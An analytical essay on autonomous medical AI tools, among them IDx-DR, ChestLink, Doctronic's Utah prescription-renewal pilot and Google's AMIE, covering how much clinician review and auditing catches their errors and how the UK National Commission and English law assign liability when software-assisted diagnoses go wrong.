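Abramoff, Tobey and Char set out the developer's position on liability in *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*. They define an AI system as autonomous when it makes clinical decisions without human oversight and its creator assumes medical liability. Making the creator liable seems right for a tool whose users can't check its answers, and it gives the company a reason to keep the task narrow. The review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls the arrangement innovative but exceptional. Other eye-screening tools have followed IDx-DR, including EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) tested AEYE-DS in three trials, reported in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*.

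### Normal X-rays and insulin doses

Oxipit's ChestLink looks for chest X-rays that are clearly normal, removes them from the radiologists' list and writes the reports itself. The radiologists read the rest. According to Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop*, the tool has European class IIb certification, and people regularly audit a sample of its reports. Hardian is a consultancy and Oxipit is its client, so Hardian's praise for the product is not independent.

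If ChestLink reports an X-ray with a small tumour as normal, the patient and her doctor have no reason to doubt the report, and the tumour may be found only after it has grown. The audit is therefore the main safeguard against such mistakes.

Blood sugar readings show within days whether an insulin dose was right. UpDoc, an AI assistant for people with diabetes, tells patients how much insulin to take within targets set by their clinician. For example, a clinician might choose a range for morning blood sugar and a rule for raising the dose by two units every three days until the patient's readings reach that range. The assistant then applies the rule, so dose changes don't have to wait for the next appointment.

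Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) tested such a tool at Stanford in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*. They randomly assigned 32 adults to a voice assistant or usual care. After eight weeks, 13 of the 16 people with the assistant had their blood sugar under control, compared with 4 of the 16 in usual care. The difference is large, but a trial this small could easily have missed a rare and dangerous insulin overdose.

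### Prescription renewals in Utah

A Utah state office can waive a rule for one company for a limited time to see whether the rule is still needed. Under such an agreement, a chatbot from the company Doctronic handles renewals of prescriptions a clinician has already written. It asks the patient about side effects and changes in health, then either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The original list of drugs eligible for renewal had 191 entries, including psychiatric medicines and birth control, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

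In Utah's pilot of Doctronic's prescription-renewal chatbot, doctors were still approving every renewal in October 2026, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* had announced the pilot in January as renewal "without physician involvement", which is the plan for a later phase. In the first phase, a doctor reviews every renewal the chatbot recommends before it reaches a pharmacist. In the second, the chatbot can send renewals directly, and the company will check 10% of cases. Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to the second phase soon. The agreement's first 12 months were due to end in October, and any extension was up to the state.

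The state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot after it had begun and asked in the spring for it to be suspended. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the board argued that a renewal is an occasion to reassess the patient. Utah continued the pilot but removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, and tightened the condition for the second phase, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The pilot would originally have advanced after 250 renewals in total, but now each group of drugs needs 250 of its own.

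The first five months of results sound good. Converted to 1,000 requests, they look like this:

| Chatbot's decision | Requests | Reviewing doctor agreed | Reviewing doctor did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 | 65 wanted more information |
| Pass to a doctor | 280 | 193 | 87 thought it overcautious |

A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned and usually agreed with the chatbot. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it raises agreement from 91% to 97%. But reviewing only the disputed cases can raise this figure, not lower it. To find out how many inappropriate renewals the first doctor missed, someone would also have to re-examine some of the 655 that doctor approved.

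The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the chatbot had gathered. If the chatbot never asked about a new heart problem, the renewal would look fine in both its assessment and the doctor's. In May, the state considered whether to require access to the patient's existing health record, which would help fill this gap (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026).

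The doctors in the first phase have two conflicting roles. They protect patients now, and their rate of agreement with the chatbot is the evidence for removing them later. If they tend to accept its recommendations, as automation bias would predict, weaker checking will make their review look less necessary. Utah could avoid this problem by having some doctors decide on the renewal before they see the recommendation. The reviewers so far have been Doctronic's own, although the state has begun an independent review.

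In a newer pilot, the AI goes further and chooses a treatment the patient has not had before. Nolla Health's app scores acne from photographs and selects one of eight creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before the app sends them. For the next 400 patients, a physician reviews prescriptions weekly, after they are sent. After that, a physician reviews at least 10% once a month. The most likely harm is dry or peeling skin, so a late review poses little risk.

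| Tool | Who sets the limits | What the tool decides | What people check |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | The developer, with FDA authorisation | Refer, or screen again in 12 months | Referred patients, at the eye appointment |
| ChestLink | The developer, with European certification | Which X-rays to report as normal | A sample of the reports |
| UpDoc | The patient's clinician | The next insulin dose | Blood sugar, which shows the effect of the dose |
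| Doctronic, first phase | The state agreement | Which renewals to recommend | Every recommended renewal, in advance |
| Doctronic, second phase | The state agreement | Which prescriptions to renew | 10% of cases |

### An AI that takes the history

Google's guardrailed AMIE, a version of its language model for conversations between patients and doctors, moves the doctor's review to the end of the consultation. The version tested in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* questions the patient by text but may not give a diagnosis or individual advice. It then writes a summary, a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a draft message to the patient. A primary care physician later reads and edits these and decides what to send.

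The researchers used 60 invented cases with actors as patients. A group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and a group of primary care physicians took histories under the same restrictions as AMIE and, like AMIE, passed their notes to a supervising physician. AMIE took better histories and proposed better plans than either group, and its plans were still better after the supervisors had edited them. Supervising AMIE took physicians less time than full consultations had in the team's earlier work.

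Clinicians don't normally talk to patients without being allowed to advise them, so this comparison probably underestimates them, as the researchers acknowledge. It also doesn't show that supervision made AMIE safe. The supervisors did not reliably improve its diagnoses, so the quality of the final plans came in large part from AMIE's drafts. A physician who reads a transcript can spot a question AMIE didn't ask, but only after the patient has left.

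### Giving each case to one reader

If doctors add little when they review an AI's work, a hospital could instead assign some cases to the AI and the rest to doctors. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) argue for this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They had radiologists estimate the probability of disease on chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's prediction and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The history improved the radiologists' accuracy, but the predictions did not on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. Predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

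The researchers compared the radiologists with someone who combines evidence correctly. The odds of disease should change as follows:

$$\text{final odds} = \text{initial odds} \times L_{\text{own}} \times L_{\text{AI}\mid\text{own}}$$

Here $L_{\text{own}}$ measures how strongly the radiologist's reading points to disease. $L_{\text{AI}\mid\text{own}}$ measures what the AI's prediction adds once she has taken her own reading into account. Suppose the odds of pneumonia start at 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. Her reading triples the odds, and the AI's prediction alone would multiply them by six. If the two are independent, the odds become 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

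Radiologists made two mistakes in this calculation. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement. If the radiologist in the example multiplied by 2.4 instead of six, she would get about 45%. They also treated the prediction as independent of their own judgement when it wasn't. If she and the AI are both responding to the same faint shadow, its prediction might justify multiplying by only 1.5, which gives 33%, and 67% would be far too high. Correcting only one of these mistakes could make her estimate less accurate, because one can make it too low and the other too high.

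Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists stop making these mistakes, it is usually best to send each case to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

| Who reads | Errors where the AI is confident (700) | Errors where it is unsure (300) | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 14 | 75 | 89 |
| Radiologist alone | 35 | 36 | 71 |
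| Radiologist who sees the AI's prediction | 21 | 45 | 66 |
| AI where confident, radiologist alone otherwise | 14 | 36 | 50 |

A hospital that tested only the first three arrangements would choose to show every radiologist every prediction, and would be satisfied with the result. MASAI took a cautious step towards the fourth arrangement. The number of radiologists who read each mammogram depended on its risk, but at least one always read it.

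Dividing the work between the AI and radiologists depends on the AI identifying the cases it is likely to get wrong, including among the hospital's own patients. The radiologists would also see mostly hard cases, which might sharpen their skills or leave them with a poor sense of what normal looks like. Neither concern seems decisive, but a hospital would have to test both.

Regulators have occasionally required a tool to work without human intervention. RAPS's *Software as a Medical Device*, a textbook on regulation, describes software that reads a laboratory test for genetic material. The FDA requires manufacturers to switch off the option for a biologist to intervene, because the AI alone is more reliable than the AI and the biologist together. The formula for combined error gives this result when a tool is very accurate and the reviewer overrides it too often.

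### How many reports to audit

Once nobody reviews each case, an audit has to reveal whether the tool still works. Suppose one in 500 of the X-rays that software like ChestLink reports as normal is in fact abnormal. (This is a share of its normal reports. It isn't the share of ill patients it misses, which could be much higher.) If radiologists reread $n$ randomly chosen reports, the chance that they come across at least one mistake is

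$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{500}\right)^n$$

For this to reach 95%, $n$ has to be 1,497. A radiologist who spends a minute rereading each report would need about 25 hours, which is a small amount of time for a large hospital. The calculation assumes she recognises every mistake. If she notices only three-quarters of them, she has to reread about 2,000 reports.

The delay in an audit is harder to accept than the cost. If the software issues 100 normal reports a day and a hospital's radiologists audit 10% of them, collecting a sample of 1,497 takes five months. In that time the software will have issued about 30 wrong reports, roughly 27 of them outside the sample. An audit protects later patients, so it suits slow diseases, where a patient may be screened again in time, much better than a collapsed lung.

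Finding one mistake is also weak evidence that the tool's error rate is too high. If the hospital accepts one mistake in 1,000 reports, a tool with exactly that error rate still has a 78% chance of making at least one mistake in 1,497 reports. Distinguishing a rate of one in 500 from one in 1,000 with reasonable confidence takes roughly 10,000 reports. Hospitals that use the same software could pool their audits. They could also add targeted checks, for instance of every patient whose next scan shows a tumour, but they would still need the random sample because only that gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate.

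Utah's thresholds look low by this standard. If doctors found no errors in 250 renewals of a group of drugs, the true error rate could still be as high as one in 84. The acne pilot will audit at least 10% of prescriptions after its first 500 patients. If it issued 500 prescriptions a month and physicians audited 10%, they would need 30 months to check 1,500. The pilot runs for one year and can continue for at most two more. That level of checking may be good enough for acne cream, but it would not have been for flecainide, which controls heart rhythm.

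### Price's proposal and the case for ownership

Nicholson Price thinks regulators should plan for tools that work without constant checking. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises his argument. Somebody must catch the flaws in medical AI. One pneumonia detector, for example, worked at the hospital where its developers built it but failed elsewhere because it had learned features of that hospital. National regulators leave some of this checking to hospitals, and hospitals without the staff or money to test AI leave it to their clinicians, who lack the time and knowledge. Medical AI therefore relies most on clinicians, the weakest safeguard, particularly in places with the fewest resources.

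For now, Price wants hospitals to give clinicians limited, clearly defined roles, with training and support. In the longer term, he wants the FDA and medical organisations to evaluate how tools perform with minimal clinician oversight in settings where expertise is scarce. Experts would spot-check the tools afterwards. A tool that passed could bring specialist skill to places without specialists.

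The evidence on how clinicians perform as checkers mostly supports him, but a small clinic would struggle to do the spot-checking alone. A rural clinic that screens 20 people a week would take about a year and a half to produce 1,497 results of any kind, even if someone reread every one. His proposal therefore needs a regulator, a developer or a network of hospitals to run the audits. Otherwise, it would remove a weak safeguard without replacing it.

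*The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) reports on a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* by two American physicians, Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman. They accept that AI can match or beat doctors at some diagnoses. But choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should take, and they don't think that choice has a single correct answer. Real patients often differ from those in trials, so good doctors often depart from the guideline, and someone must answer for that decision. In Parsons and Rodman's view, the clinician's lasting role is to accept the risk of deciding without being certain, and to be accountable for what she decides.

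Parsons and Rodman say that a clinician who will have to answer for the result weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences. She probably does, but this doesn't always help the patient, since fear of blame can also lead doctors to order unnecessary tests. They argue more convincingly that a clinician is really responsible for a decision only if she still reasons about it. By that test, the physician whose name will appear on Doctronic's automatic renewals won't be meaningfully responsible for them.

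Price has the better case on diagnostic decisions. When a 50-year-old with diabetes has her eyes photographed, a reading centre can establish whether she has more than mild retinopathy, and her wishes don't affect the answer. Her family doctor can't read the image and would add nothing by signing the result. Parsons and Rodman would have little reason to object, because the decision they care about comes later, when the patient and an eye specialist discuss whether to start treatment.

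Treatment decisions are harder to automate and to spot-check. An 84-year-old woman who lives alone takes insulin and recently fell when her blood sugar dropped too low. Tighter control would lower her risk of eye and kidney damage over many years but make another fall more likely this winter. Software could estimate both risks, but it can't determine how much each matters to her, and a spot-check couldn't establish whether the choice was right. Here Parsons and Rodman are right that a clinician should talk to her and take responsibility for her blood sugar target.

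Once they have agreed on a looser target, someone still has to work out the dose every few days. This is also a treatment decision, but it is mostly arithmetic, and her blood sugar will show whether the dose was right. Requiring a doctor to approve each change would slow the treatment without making it reflect her wishes any better. The rule that clinicians must own treatment is too broad for doses like these, and it also fits prescription renewals awkwardly. Software can determine whether two drugs interact, and auditors can check the answer, but Doctronic's questions about side effects may never cover whether the woman, at 84, still wants to take the drug.

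## The UK National Commission and the question of who is liable

A clinician who is responsible for a decision she made with the help of software may also be held responsible for the software's mistakes. In September 2025 the MHRA set up an independent body, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, to advise it on new rules. The Commission's scope included how to manage and distribute legal liability, according to Quarterly Medical Law Review's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026). Two practising doctors led it, the eye specialist Alastair Denniston and the general practitioner Henrietta Hughes, who is also England's Patient Safety Commissioner. The Commission's *Summary minutes* for November 2025 show that its members already thought unclear liability was a significant obstacle to adoption.

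The Commission consulted far more widely than the MHRA's earlier workshops, which had asked a few invited experts about explanations. Its call for evidence closed in February 2026 and drew 761 responses (MHRA, 2026). A UK government report on the Commission's other research describes online discussions with 117 people from 31 professional and provider organisations, as well as meetings with companies and lawyers. Because anyone could answer the call for evidence, its percentages describe the people who chose to respond, not clinicians or patients in general.

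### What health professionals said

Professionals wanted AI to support their judgement and expected to remain accountable for clinical decisions, but they gave reasons why their oversight might fail. They thought colleagues would trust a tool too much when short of time, especially if it seemed authoritative or somebody had endorsed it. They worried that trainees would get less practice at reasoning for themselves. They also said that in some organisations staff, particularly junior ones, may not feel safe challenging an AI. Most of the experiments on automation bias could not have detected this problem, because each participant worked alone and had no consultant to contradict.

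In the call for evidence, professionals said that a lack of AI-specific training made automation bias more likely. Healthcare providers wanted structured training for their staff. Companies added that the people who govern AI in a hospital also need training, because they have to interpret signs that a tool is becoming unsafe.

Safety reporting was another weak point. The UK's Yellow Card scheme, which collects reports of suspected side effects from medicines and incidents involving medical devices, already covers AI devices, but some professionals did not know this. Others said that heavy workloads lead staff to report too few safety incidents of any kind. Participants in the discussions said it was hard to record near misses, in which somebody catches an error before it does harm.

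Companies at a meeting run by the trade association techUK argued that reports from clinicians would never be enough. They wanted tools to log their own performance and hospitals to build reporting into electronic records. They have a good point, because a clinician can report only the errors she notices. If she and the software both miss a tumour, nobody files a report until the patient comes back ill. A log of the software's output and her decision would let the hospital check both against the eventual diagnosis.

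Professionals distinguished being accountable for a decision from being legally liable for the harm. A doctor may have to explain her decision to the patient and her employer even if a court would hold the manufacturer liable. The professionals also described the emotional burden of overseeing AI without clear guidance on when to rely on it or how to challenge it.

### Where patients and companies disagreed

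Patients and members of the public wanted stricter rules than professionals did. In the call for evidence, 77% of patients and the public thought the current framework too loose or somewhat loose, compared with 52% of professionals and 38% of healthcare providers. Among industry respondents, 65% thought it too restrictive or somewhat restrictive.

Respondents were similarly split over liability. Three-quarters of patients and the public thought existing law unfit for AI, compared with half of professionals. Most industry respondents (62%) thought the law worked in most cases but left some gaps, and 14% thought it sufficient. The companies at techUK's meeting worried that clinicians would become "liability sinks", but preferred clearer guidance to new legislation. That preference also suits them, since new legislation might well make manufacturers liable more often.

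All these groups supported human oversight. In a survey of 2,214 UK adults described in the government's report, respondents found every use of AI less acceptable without human oversight, with the largest drop for high-risk clinical uses. The survey measured how much people value a clinician's check, but not how many errors the check catches. A regulator that required a check because the public wanted one could reassure patients without making them much safer.

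### What the Commission recommended

The Commission published its final report on 10 September 2026, with 44 recommendations. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the Commission's proposal for staged authorisation to a learner driver's L-plates. Hospitals would use a new model under close supervision and tight limits, and the manufacturer would get fuller authorisation once the model had proved safe in practice. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the first users could be healthcare providers that have shown they are ready for AI.

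Clinicians in the first stage would probably supervise the tool and produce the evidence for moving it to the next stage, like the doctors in Utah's prescribing pilot. As in Utah, that evidence would be stronger if they reached their own answers before seeing the model's.

The Commission also wants monitoring to continue for as long as a device is in use. Manufacturers would report on performance more regularly, and the MHRA would improve the Yellow Card scheme. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* predicts more work for organisations that use AI, because they would have to collect performance data and respond to it. The president of the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the monitoring because it would give doctors confidence to use the tools. It could also free doctors from having to watch for a slow decline in accuracy, which is rarely visible in one doctor's cases.

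The Commission also recommends that the MHRA give manufacturers guidance on considering human factors during development, design and testing, according to *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026) from HSSIB, which investigates patient safety problems in England's health service. Human factors are the ways people's abilities, workload and surroundings affect how they use a tool. Such guidance could encourage manufacturers to test whether typical users catch a tool's errors, but it would not oblige them to.

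The Commission proposes a "shared-responsibility model", in which manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators each have their own duties. Providers would train their staff. Contracts between a manufacturer and a hospital would set out who controls which risks, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities", as HTN quotes the report.

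MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) came out on 6 October. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) reports that the MHRA accepted all 44 recommendations and chose ten priorities for the next year, including workforce training and stronger accountability. The response made no immediate change to the law, so harmed patients still have to rely on rules that courts and Parliament developed before modern AI.

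### One missed bleed, two versions

Suppose a 58-year-old man arrives at an NHS hospital in England with a sudden, severe headache. He has a small bleed around his brain. A radiologist reads his CT scan with software that marks suspected bleeds.

In the first version, the software misses the bleed, and the radiologist accepts its result and clears the scan. In the second, the software marks the bleed, but she thinks it is a flaw in the image, overrides the software and clears the scan. Either way, the man goes home, and two days later a larger bleed leaves him disabled.

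In its call for evidence, the MHRA asked people to consider the same two situations, one in which a professional follows a wrong answer and one in which she overrides a correct one. Respondents disagreed about who should be liable, and the MHRA's summary doesn't separate their answers by situation. There is little English case law on medical AI to settle the question, but the general rules of English law suggest who the man could sue.

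| Claim | She accepts a wrong all-clear | She overrides a correct warning |
|---|---|---|
| Against the hospital, for her negligence | Possible if the bleed was clear enough that she should have seen it | Possible if she had no good reason to dismiss the mark |
| Against the hospital, for its own negligence | Possible if, for example, it ignored signs that the tool was failing | Possible if, for example, it gave her too little time to read the scan |
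| Against the manufacturer, for negligence | Possible if careless design, testing or warnings led to the miss | Very difficult, because the software was right |
| Against the manufacturer, for a defective product | Possible, but it is uncertain whether the law covers this software | Very difficult, for the same reason |

The patient can't sue the software because, as Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* explains, AI has no legal personality in England and Wales. He could sue the radiologist personally, but patients normally sue the hospital, which is legally responsible for its employees' negligence.

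The court would decide whether she was negligent using the *Bolam* test, named after a 1957 case. Under this test, a doctor is not negligent if she acted as a responsible body of doctors in her field would have. A later case, *Bolitho*, added that the other doctors' opinion must be logically defensible. In the first version, the radiologist could argue that responsible colleagues also rely on the software for faint bleeds. A court might accept this if good evidence supported the practice, but probably not if she had barely looked at the scan herself.

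In English courts, the man must also prove that the mistake more likely than not caused his disability. If prompt treatment would have given him only a 40% chance of avoiding the disability, he would normally get no compensation for it, even if the radiologist was plainly careless.

Suing the manufacturer would be harder still. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. But the Act defines a product as goods or electricity, and it is unclear whether that includes software supplied without a physical device. A European Union directive counts software as a product and applies to products marketed from December 2026.

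Even if the Act covers the software, one wrong answer doesn't make it defective. If the manufacturer truthfully stated that the software finds 95% of bleeds, it will miss one in 20, and this man's may be one of those. He would have to show that the software was less safe than people could reasonably expect, perhaps because it missed far more small bleeds than the manufacturer had disclosed, and he is unlikely to have the data to do so.

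### Why clinicians may become liability sinks

In both versions, the simplest claim is against the hospital for the radiologist's mistake, because her name is on the report and lawyers know how to judge a radiologist's work. Few people outside the company can explain why the software missed the bleed.

Lawyers, regulators and doctors' defence organisations discussed this problem at a meeting held for the Commission at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. They said liability often falls on health professionals, who have little influence over how a tool works or how a hospital introduces it. Some contracts add to the problem, and so does calling a product "decision support", which implies that the clinician is responsible for the decision and any mistake.

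The term "liability sink" can mislead when applied to NHS doctors, because they rarely pay damages themselves. NHS Resolution runs the schemes that cover negligence claims against NHS organisations in England, and it published guidance on AI and liability to accompany the Commission's report. The radiologist could still face an investigation by her employer and a complaint to the General Medical Council, which can start proceedings that end her career. She would therefore bear much of the blame even though the NHS would pay most of the damages. Doctors in private practice depend on their own insurance or indemnity.

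According to Medical Protection, a doctors' defence organisation, the Commission recognised that clinicians could become a liability sink and observed that professionals should not be accountable for risks they cannot realistically manage. For example, suppose that in the first version of the case the manufacturer had updated the software a week earlier, and the update missed more small bleeds. The radiologist trusted it because the old software had been reliable and nobody had told her about the change. The manufacturer could have tested the update and the hospital could have monitored its results, but she could have done neither while reading one scan.

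### The American boards' answer

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the American authorities that license and discipline physicians. Its policy, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), holds the physician ultimately responsible for the use of AI. Under the policy, physicians should be ready to give a reason for following an AI's recommendation, and should document why if they depart from it.

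The policy has some advantages. A patient knows who has to explain the decision, and a doctor can't blame the computer. It is also fair to require a reason for following the advice as well as for rejecting it, because otherwise agreeing would always be easier.

But a doctor can give a reason only for what she knows. In the first version, the radiologist might write that she saw no bleed and the software agreed. This would be true, but a licensing board would learn nothing from it about the faulty update. The policy makes her responsible without giving her more control over the tool. It is guidance about professional discipline and does not decide lawsuits, although a patient's lawyer could cite it as evidence of what a careful doctor should do.

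### How jurors judged a radiologist who disagreed with AI

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues tested how AI affects blame in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). More than 1,300 American adults read about a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. The radiologist's mistake was the same in every version of a given case, but the researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the problem or missed it too. Participants then judged, as jurors would, whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

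In the brain bleed case, about 73% of participants sided with the patient if the AI had flagged the bleed, and 50% did if the AI had also missed it. In the cancer case, the figures were 79% and 64%. Participants judged the radiologist about as harshly when she had not used AI as when the AI had made the same mistake, so the AI's mistake gave her little protection.

Some extra blame is reasonable, because a radiologist who has received a warning has more reason to look again. But how much more depends on how often the warnings are wrong, and people who know that a patient had a bleed may forget that many similar warnings were false. When the researchers also told participants how often the AI's flags were wrong, the share who sided with the patient in the brain bleed case fell from 73% to about 49%. The effect was smaller for cancer.

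The participants read a short summary and did not discuss it with other jurors or hear expert witnesses. Also, a judge normally decides English negligence claims without a jury. A judge may resist hindsight better, but lawyers would still find the flag in the record and use it when negotiating a settlement.

### What fear of blame does to overrides

A doctor who expects this extra blame may accept flags that she thinks are wrong. Let $p$ be the chance of a bleed, in her judgement, after she has considered both the scan and the software's mark. Let $C$ be the burden of ordering more tests and $L$ the burden of missing a bleed. She should clear the scan when the expected burden of a miss is smaller than the burden of the tests:

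$$pL < C, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose the doctor would normally clear a scan if the chance of a bleed was below 2%. If she thinks only about blame, and overruling a flag makes her 1.46 times as likely to lose a lawsuit over a miss (73% instead of 50%), then $L$ rises by the same factor and her threshold falls to about 1.4%. A patient with a 1.7% chance of a bleed will now have further tests, perhaps including a needle in the lower back to sample spinal fluid. His chance of a bleed, $p$, already accounts for the software's flag, so the extra tests are due only to the change in the doctor's legal risk.

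Real doctors consider much more than the risk of a lawsuit, so the effect may be smaller. Deferring to the software would also help a doctor catch a few bleeds she would otherwise have missed. But she would gradually come to treat its flags as instructions, and a hospital that then recorded fewer overrides might conclude that the software had become more accurate.

Fear of blame affects doctors less when the software finds nothing. A doctor who still suspects a bleed can order more tests with little risk of a lawsuit, although she may have to justify the delay and cost. Fear of blame therefore mostly discourages her from dismissing false alarms, which is one of her main tasks in checking the software.

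Hospitals could reduce the distortion by recording how often each tool's flags are wrong for their own patients. If nine in ten flags were false alarms, a doctor who dismissed one after a careful look could show that her decision was reasonable at the time. Professional bodies could publish guidance on when an override is acceptable, which would also help a court apply the *Bolam* test.

### Whether the law should change

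Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims and so has an interest in reducing their liability, welcomed the Commission's warning about liability sinks. Its deputy medical director, Sarah Townley, called it "disappointing" that the report made no specific recommendations on updating product liability law (Healthcare Management, *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*). She argues that responsibility should lie with whoever is best able to control or reduce a risk, and that clearer liability would encourage developers to design safer tools.

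The National Commission had some reason to hold back. It was advising a regulator of medicines and devices, which can't rewrite the law of negligence. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, had also begun a review of product liability in 2025. But liability was within the National Commission's scope, and its own evidence showed that most respondents thought the law had gaps or was unfit. techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted* reports that unclear liability was creating a "climate of fear" for developers and the organisations that use their products.

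Better contracts won't fill the gap completely. A contract can determine whether the hospital or the manufacturer ultimately pays, but it normally gives the patient no new claim, and a small clinic may have to accept a large supplier's terms. The Commission also asked the Department of Health and Social Care to bring healthcare organisations together to make sure patients can get redress. This could help the man with the bleed, depending on what the organisations agree.

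Medical Protection's reform would mainly help in the first version of his case. If the law clearly treated software as a product, he would have a better chance of a claim against the manufacturer, and the hospital could more easily recover some of the cost. The reform would not help the radiologist in the second version, because the software was right. Yet Bernstein's experiment suggests that she would attract the most blame in that version.

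There are also good reasons for clinicians to keep some professional responsibility. A radiologist who approves scans without opening them should not escape liability just because the software was also wrong. Quarterly Medical Law Review argues that human supervisors should be liable for negligent supervision, but that clinicians should not become liability sinks. These two positions are compatible if, as Crootof and colleagues suggest, a clinician's responsibility depends on whether she had the means to make the decision properly.

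If the bleed was obvious and the clinician had enough time, she should answer for missing it, whatever the software reported. If her hospital gave her too many scans to read properly, the hospital should bear most of the responsibility. If an untested update caused the miss, the manufacturer should. The patient can't easily find out which of these happened. It would be fairer to let him claim from the hospital in every case and leave the hospital to recover the money from the manufacturer, since the hospital has the contract, the records and the lawyers.
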